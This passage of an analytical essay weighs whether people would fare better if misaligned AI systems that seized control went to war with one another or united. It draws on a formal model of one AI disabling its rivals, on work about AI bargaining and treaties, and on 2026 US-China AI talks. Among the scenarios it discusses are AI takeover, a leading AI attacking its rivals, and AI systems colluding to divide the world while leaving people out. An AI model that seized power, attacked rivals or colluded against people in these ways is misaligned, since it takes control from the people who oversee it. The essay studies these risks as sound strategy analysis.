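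In the basic version, only about 23% chose the step to extinction, from 80% of people dying to everyone dying. Most people seem to have been thinking of the number of deaths, since going from nobody to 80% kills four times as many people. The share rose to about 47% when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and to about 77% when participants were told that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long and far better future.

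These answers matter for the AI choice because the example has so far valued recovery at 100 whether or not most people die on the way to it. If a world without catastrophe is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, anyone who thinks the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead is bigger than the step from there to extinction must value 80% dead at less than 50, even though humanity survives. Suppose that every recovery in the conflict world came after losses on that scale, while recovery under the unified order was peaceful and still worth 100. Conflict would then have the higher expected value only if its recoveries were worth more than 48.5. Most participants in the basic version would therefore reject conflict or find it about as good as the unified order, while most of those who had read about a wonderful future might still accept it.

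The experiments don't measure how much people value bleak survival, because participants weren't comparing extinction with a future in which people survive but never regain power. The wonderful-future version shows only that people care about the quality of what survives. It is also unclear how participants would judge a loss of power. One of the safety leaders asked how much control most people have even today over how they spend their time. Someone who feels they have little control now might consider AI rule a small change, at least if it was comfortable.

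Researchers could measure this more directly by describing life under a unified AI order and asking people the lowest chance of recovery at which they would give it up for a gamble between recovery and painless extinction. For someone who judges by expected value, that chance equals the value of bleak survival as a share of the value of recovery, so researchers could compare it with the 13.7% threshold.

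But a person's answer would also depend on their caution. Someone who judges by expected value and thinks bleak survival is worth 10 would name 10%, and they should prefer conflict. A cautious person who follows Buchak's rule with a k of 2 and thinks bleak survival is worth only 1 would also name 10%, but they should prefer the unified order. Researchers would have to measure attitudes to risk as well to tell these people apart, and people disagree about whose attitude should count.

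### Votes and averages

Even good surveys wouldn't show which option is morally better. People have some authority on how much they would mind having no power, though they may misjudge a life they have never tried. They have much less authority on what future generations would want, or on how to weigh one person's suffering against another's freedom. If adding a sentence about a wonderful future can change a majority's verdict on extinction, it isn't clear which verdict a government should follow.

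Popular attitudes still matter for consent, but the same survey can favour different options depending on how we combine the answers. Suppose 60% of people value bleak survival at 5 and 40% value it at 40. If everyone judged by expected value, a majority would vote for conflict. But the average value is 19, and at that value the unified order has the higher expected value, 17.8 to 14.7. Choosing between the vote and the average means deciding whether strong preferences should count for more than weak ones, and another survey on the same question wouldn't settle that.

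## Whether people could steer toward rivalry or unification

A preference between the two worlds matters only if somebody can act on it. People who had lost control to misaligned AI systems would have little influence over whether those systems fought. Before any such loss of control, companies and governments decide how many advanced systems exist, how closely they follow one another and how well they can defend themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model of how such decisions affect whether one system comes to dominate the rest.

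### A race between attack and defence

The model begins with an AI system that knows it is the first to become powerful enough to attack. It wants to disable any rival that might later get in its way. Let A be the time it needs to plan and carry out an attack, D the time the next system needs to put up a defence, and L the lag between the two systems. The first system wins, and becomes the only power, if

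A < L + D.

The lag gives the leader a large advantage. If attack and defence each take ten days, the leader wins even if its rival is only an hour behind.

Each system also needs time after its creation to become able to plan an attack or a defence. The model assumes that both need the same amount, so it cancels out, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the speed of this growth doesn't affect who wins. Bostrom had argued that it does. In his example, two projects are six months apart, and each takes nine months to get from human level to the point where the AI mostly improves itself, then three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader is therefore superintelligent three months before its rival's AI is mostly improving itself. The disagreement is about whether a much stronger attacker could break through a finished defence, which the model rules out.

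Nobody knows the three times, but guesses about them can be used to estimate the chance of a single winner. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects a lag of months and attack and defence times of days, with defence taking about half as long as attack. This person thinks there is a 90% chance that the lag is the longest of the three times and a 2% chance that the defence time is. The leader wins in both cases, so the chance of a single winner is at least 92%. It could be higher, because the leader also wins in the other 8% of cases if the lag and the defence time add up to more than the attack time.

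In another of their examples, the mean attack time is 30 (days, say), the mean lag is 15 and the mean defence time is 3. On average, the rival's defence is ready after 18 days, 12 days before the attack. The standard deviations are 3, 3 and 1, so the standard deviation of that 12-day gap is √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4 days. The leader therefore has about a 0.3% chance of striking before the defence is ready.

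That result is extreme because the guesses are so precise. The leader's chance would be about 18% if all three standard deviations were three times as large, and about 92% if they stayed the same but the mean lag grew from 15 days to 33.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that attackers have the advantage. If a program has a hundred flaws and the attacker and defender can each find only one, the defender has a 1% chance of fixing the flaw the attacker found. The advantage may pass to the defender when both put far more resources into the search, because a defender who finds nearly every flaw leaves little to exploit. But if defence takes longer than attack, the leader wins however small its lead, so adding developers to narrow that lead wouldn't help.

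### Reasons not to attack

In a fuller version of the model, an AI system that could attack does so only if it expects to gain more than it would by leaving its rivals alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it values winning at 100, peace at 40 and a failed attack at 20. It then attacks if it thinks it has more than a 25% chance of winning. If its rivals would punish a failed attack severely enough to lower that value from 20 to −100, the system would need more than a 70% chance.

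Developers could also reduce what an AI system would gain from ruling alone, for instance by building it to care little about the distant future. If winning were worth only 50 and a failed attack were still worth 20, the system would need a 67% chance of winning before it attacked.

A system that isn't sure whether it is in the lead has more reason to defend itself, since a rival may already be preparing to strike. Having more rivals has a similar effect, because a system with an independent 90% chance of beating each of five rivals has only a 59% chance of beating them all. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest keeping AI systems uncertain about their position and about one another's abilities. Their proposals all aim to keep several systems in existence, because they think people are less likely to lose all influence among several AI powers than under one. They point out that anyone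 who considers a single power safer can reverse the advice.

Goldstein, writing alone about war between AI systems and people, gives nearly the opposite advice about information. He wants people to measure AI abilities more carefully, because two sides that disagree about who would win are more likely to fight. The recommendations differ because, in the model, AI systems can't avoid a fight by bargaining, so doubt about who would win discourages an attack. When bargaining is possible, that doubt can prevent a deal that both sides would have accepted. Hiding what AI systems can do might therefore prevent a war or cause one, depending on whether they can make treaties.

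The model also has only one round, in which each system decides without knowing what the other has chosen, and an attack either succeeds or fails completely. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that relaxing these assumptions would change the direction of their main proposals. But leaving out bargaining is a serious gap for the choice between a unified order and a conflict world. If several AI systems survived the first round, they might fight, coexist peacefully or sign a binding treaty, and a treaty would create a unified order without a winner.

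Most of the proposals work by making attacks less attractive, so they favour peaceful coexistence over war. They would do little to help someone who wants the conflict world in the example.

### Who holds the levers, and for how long

| Lever | Who holds it | When it expires | Which way it pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and spacing of developers | Companies, investors, governments | When the leading system can attack | Close rivals favour several powers, a long lead favours one |
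| Diversity of models | Developers | When AI systems design their own successors | Toward several powers, perhaps with more disputes |
| Access to computing power | Chip makers, governments that control exports | When AI systems control enough chips | Depends on who goes short |
| Defensive technology | Developers, software companies, security agencies | When the first serious attack begins | Toward several powers |
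| Joint or compatible systems | Leading developers, perhaps with government approval | When developers have fixed how their systems bargain | Away from war |

The number of developers matters less than the gap between the first two. A tenth company two years behind the leader does little to shorten that gap. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also doubt that more developers would make people safer overall, because a larger group would find it harder to agree never to build power-seeking AI systems, and people would have more systems to watch and disable.

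Diversity makes it harder for an attacker to defeat every system. If the five rivals all had the same flaw, an attacker with a 90% chance of exploiting it might have a 90% chance of beating all five, compared with 59% if its chance against each were an independent 90%. Different systems may also gain more from trading with one another, which gives them a reason to keep the peace. But a method that aligns one system may not work on a very different one, and systems with little in common may find it harder to agree on a fair bargain.

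A general shortage of computing power can have the opposite effect to a shortage for one side. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the rival is 51 days behind, so the leader wins by one day. If a shortage makes both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days, but the rival's defence is ready after 126. The shortage helps the rival only because attack takes longer than defence and the lag is short. If the rival were 200 days behind, the shortage would have to make attack and defence take more than four times as long.

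Denying chips only to whoever is behind puts them further behind, which makes a single winner more likely. The United States already limits China's access to advanced AI chips, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the restrictions would continue, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). There are exceptions, such as the licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 processors mentioned in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But if the two most advanced systems were both American, restrictions on China wouldn't change the gap between them.

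Defensive technology has fewer drawbacks. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* cites seL4, the core of an operating system, which lets each part of a program reach only what it has permission to use. Mathematical proofs show that the parts stay isolated, so a break-in to one doesn't open the rest. Autonomous vehicles and other systems that used seL4 withstood attacks in a test by the American military research agency DARPA. The essay also suggests making the National Security Agency tell American companies about security flaws it has discovered or bought, early enough for them to fix the flaws before anyone publishes them.

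Better security would protect people as well as AI systems, because a misaligned AI would find it harder to take over power stations or weapons. But if a misaligned AI ran on computers that nobody could break into, people would find it harder to shut it down.

### One joint system or several compatible ones

In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges compares two ways rival developers could try to prevent a war between their systems. They could keep the systems separate but make them compatible enough to strike bargains, or build one system together.

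Torges worries that AI systems might fail to reach a deal even if each did exactly what its makers wanted. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, although both governments would have considered it a catastrophe. More simply, two friends who would rather go to a concert together than alone may still go separately if one insists on Bach and the other on Stravinsky.

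AI systems that learned separately might have different ideas of a fair division, as people from different cultures do. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a second player a share of some money, and if the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Torges cites research in which average offers by students at Western universities were usually between 42% and 48%, while averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. An AI system that considered 30% a fair offer might face another that had learned to refuse anything below 45%.

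The AI systems couldn't easily settle a dispute about fairness themselves, because they would first have to agree on a method for deciding what was fair. Each method would favour one side, so they would disagree about that too. Torges thinks developers are better placed to settle it, partly because they can't yet tell which arrangement would benefit their own system most, but can see that a war would be terrible for all of them.

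Developers could make their systems compatible by agreeing on how to reward them in training, or by letting them practise bargaining with one another before release. Developers would mostly keep to such an agreement without outside enforcement, because breaking it would put their own systems at risk. Building a joint system would remove the need for AI systems to bargain at all. It would also give the partners less reason to race, and they would find it difficult to leave the arrangement.

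Torges tentatively prefers a joint system, especially in a close race. But the partners would have to agree on what the system should value, and pooling their resources might speed up AI development. Running a merged project is also harder than following a shared standard. Countries have built the International Space Station and the CERN physics laboratory together, mainly to share costs and expertise, but Torges knows of no case where rivals merged just to solve a coordination problem. Competition law might also stop companies from attempting a merger.

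This comparison is about preventing failed bargains, and it changes if alignment has failed too. A misaligned joint system that took control would be a unified AI order from the start. Misaligned but compatible systems might coexist, or they might use their bargaining skill to divide the world among themselves and leave people out. Both of Torges's options make a conflict world less likely, but neither guarantees that people would do well in the resulting peace.

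The terms of the bargain could matter more than the number of systems. Torges thinks developers might agree, for example, on a common measure of welfare for their systems to maximise together. If that measure gave weight to people keeping control of their own lives, and the systems kept to it even though their training had otherwise failed, people might regain some power in a later treaty. In the example, such recovery within a unified order is rare but extremely valuable.

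### Agreements among people and agreements among AI systems

An agreement among AI systems could last much longer than one between companies or governments, which binds people, and only while they are in charge. People might also have no part in the AI systems' agreement. In *AI 2027*, the governments think they are making peace while their superintelligences settle the real terms.

The agreements of 2026 are all between humans. In September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which use different names for the talks. The American name, "Super Intelligence Dialogue", uses President Trump's term for AI in general, so it doesn't limit the talks to systems far more capable than people.

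The White House promised a meeting by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). That month, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share good ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command, the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen and, by Bessent's account, agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this promise.

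The incident channel could help prevent a war between people. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese laboratory, Washington could use it to tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. Keeping people involved in military decisions would make it harder for AI systems to use a country's weapons to fight one another or seize power. Both measures help mainly by making people less likely to lose control, since an AI system that had already taken over an army would have no reason to honour either.

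VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who warned against a "handover" of society to AI. Trump has said that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI.

In the terms of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the effect of a pause depends on who joins it. If only the leading company stops, the lag between it and its rivals shrinks, and a world of several powers becomes more likely. If everyone stops for the same time, the lag stays the same, but developers can use the pause to fix security flaws and shorten the defence time. A general pause also gives people more time to solve alignment and to gather evidence while they can still act on it.

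### What a percentage point is worth

Suppose, in the example, that people have lost control and the AI systems are equally likely to fight or unite. The expected value is then 7.925, halfway between 10.5 for war and 5.35 for unification. If steering raised the chance of war from 50% to 51%, the expected value would rise by about 0.05, one hundredth of the difference between the two outcomes.

Suppose instead that somebody improves the unified order, raising the chance of recovery there from 1% to 2% and lowering the chance of bleak survival from 89% to 88%. This adds 0.95 to the value of the unified order. Since the order arises only half the time, the overall gain is about 0.48, roughly nine times the gain from raising the chance of war by one percentage point.

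These gains also have to be discounted for the chance that people never lose control. If that chance is 90%, and keeping control is worth 100, the figures are:

| Change of one percentage point | Gain after control is lost | Gain seen from today |
|---|---|---|
| War instead of a unified order | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Recovery instead of bleak survival under a unified order | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Keeping control instead of losing it | n/a | 0.92 |

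A percentage point is harder to gain in some rows than in others. Raising the chance of recovery under a unified order from 1% to 2% means doubling it, which might be far harder than raising the chance of war from 50% to 51%. If it were more than about nine times as hard, someone who trusted the example's numbers would do better to work on making war more likely.

But the gain from war depends on much more doubtful assumptions than the gain from recovery. If bleak survival is worth 20 instead of 5, an extra point of war loses about 0.04, while an extra point of recovery under the unified order still gains 0.40. Anyone who prefers recovery to bleak survival should welcome that extra point of recovery, whatever their attitude to risk. Someone who thought there was a 60% chance that war was better by 5.15, and a 40% chance that it was worse by the same amount, would expect to gain only about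 0.01 from an extra point of war.

### Actions that backfire

Even a small increase in the chance of losing control can outweigh the benefits of steering. Suppose a government pays for several new AI companies to prevent a single winner, and this raises the chance of war after a loss of control from 50% to 60%. Seen from today, the expected gain is about 0.05. If the extra competition also raises the chance of losing control from 10% to 10.06%, the gain disappears.

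Trying to create a stable unified order through a single winner could start a war among people before any AI system takes control. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that if one project seems about to take over the world, rival powers, some of them with nuclear weapons, may attack it first.

Apparently harmless safety rules can have similar effects. Torges suggests requiring developers to test each new AI system against existing ones in a sealed environment, so that later systems learn to get along with earlier ones. But later systems would then have to adapt to whichever came first, which would give every developer another reason to hurry. Critch and Krueger discuss possible bad side effects for each of their 29 research directions, and say that leaving out every direction with such effects would have produced "a very empty document".

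### Starting a war on purpose

Someone who accepted the example's figures might go further and try to turn AI systems against one another, for instance by forging evidence that one of them had broken a treaty. Suppose that if the systems found out, they would agree to exterminate people, who would otherwise have lived under the unified order. A successful provocation raises expected value by 5.15, and a discovered one lowers it by 5.35. The attempt is therefore worth making only if it is more likely to start a war than to get everyone killed. It is hard to see why people should expect those odds when they would be trying to deceive systems much more capable than themselves.

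A provoked war might also be worse than the average war in the example. People could make conflict more likely by training AI systems to distrust or hate their rivals, but spiteful systems are also more likely to torture people for leverage or revenge. If the chance of the worst outcome in such a war rose from 1% to a little over 6%, and the chance of extinction fell by the same amount, war would lose its advantage. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers deliberate cruelty by powerful agents one of the largest sources of extreme future suffering. It wants developers to make AI systems more cooperative, and thinks this is valuable for anyone who cares about the long-run future.

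That last claim is too strong for misaligned systems that would cooperate only with one another. If the example's numbers are right, helping them make peace would leave people worse off on average. Someone who believed those numbers could reasonably decline to help with such a treaty, or help only if it gave people better terms. Declining would be a much smaller step than starting the war, and it wouldn't require anyone to risk billions of lives without permission.

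Timing is also a problem for any plan to start a war among AI systems deliberately. People can influence AI systems most while they still control the laboratories and data centres, but they can then still try to keep control, which is far better than gambling on either war or a unified AI order. The case for war is stronger once they have lost control, but by then they have few ways to start one.
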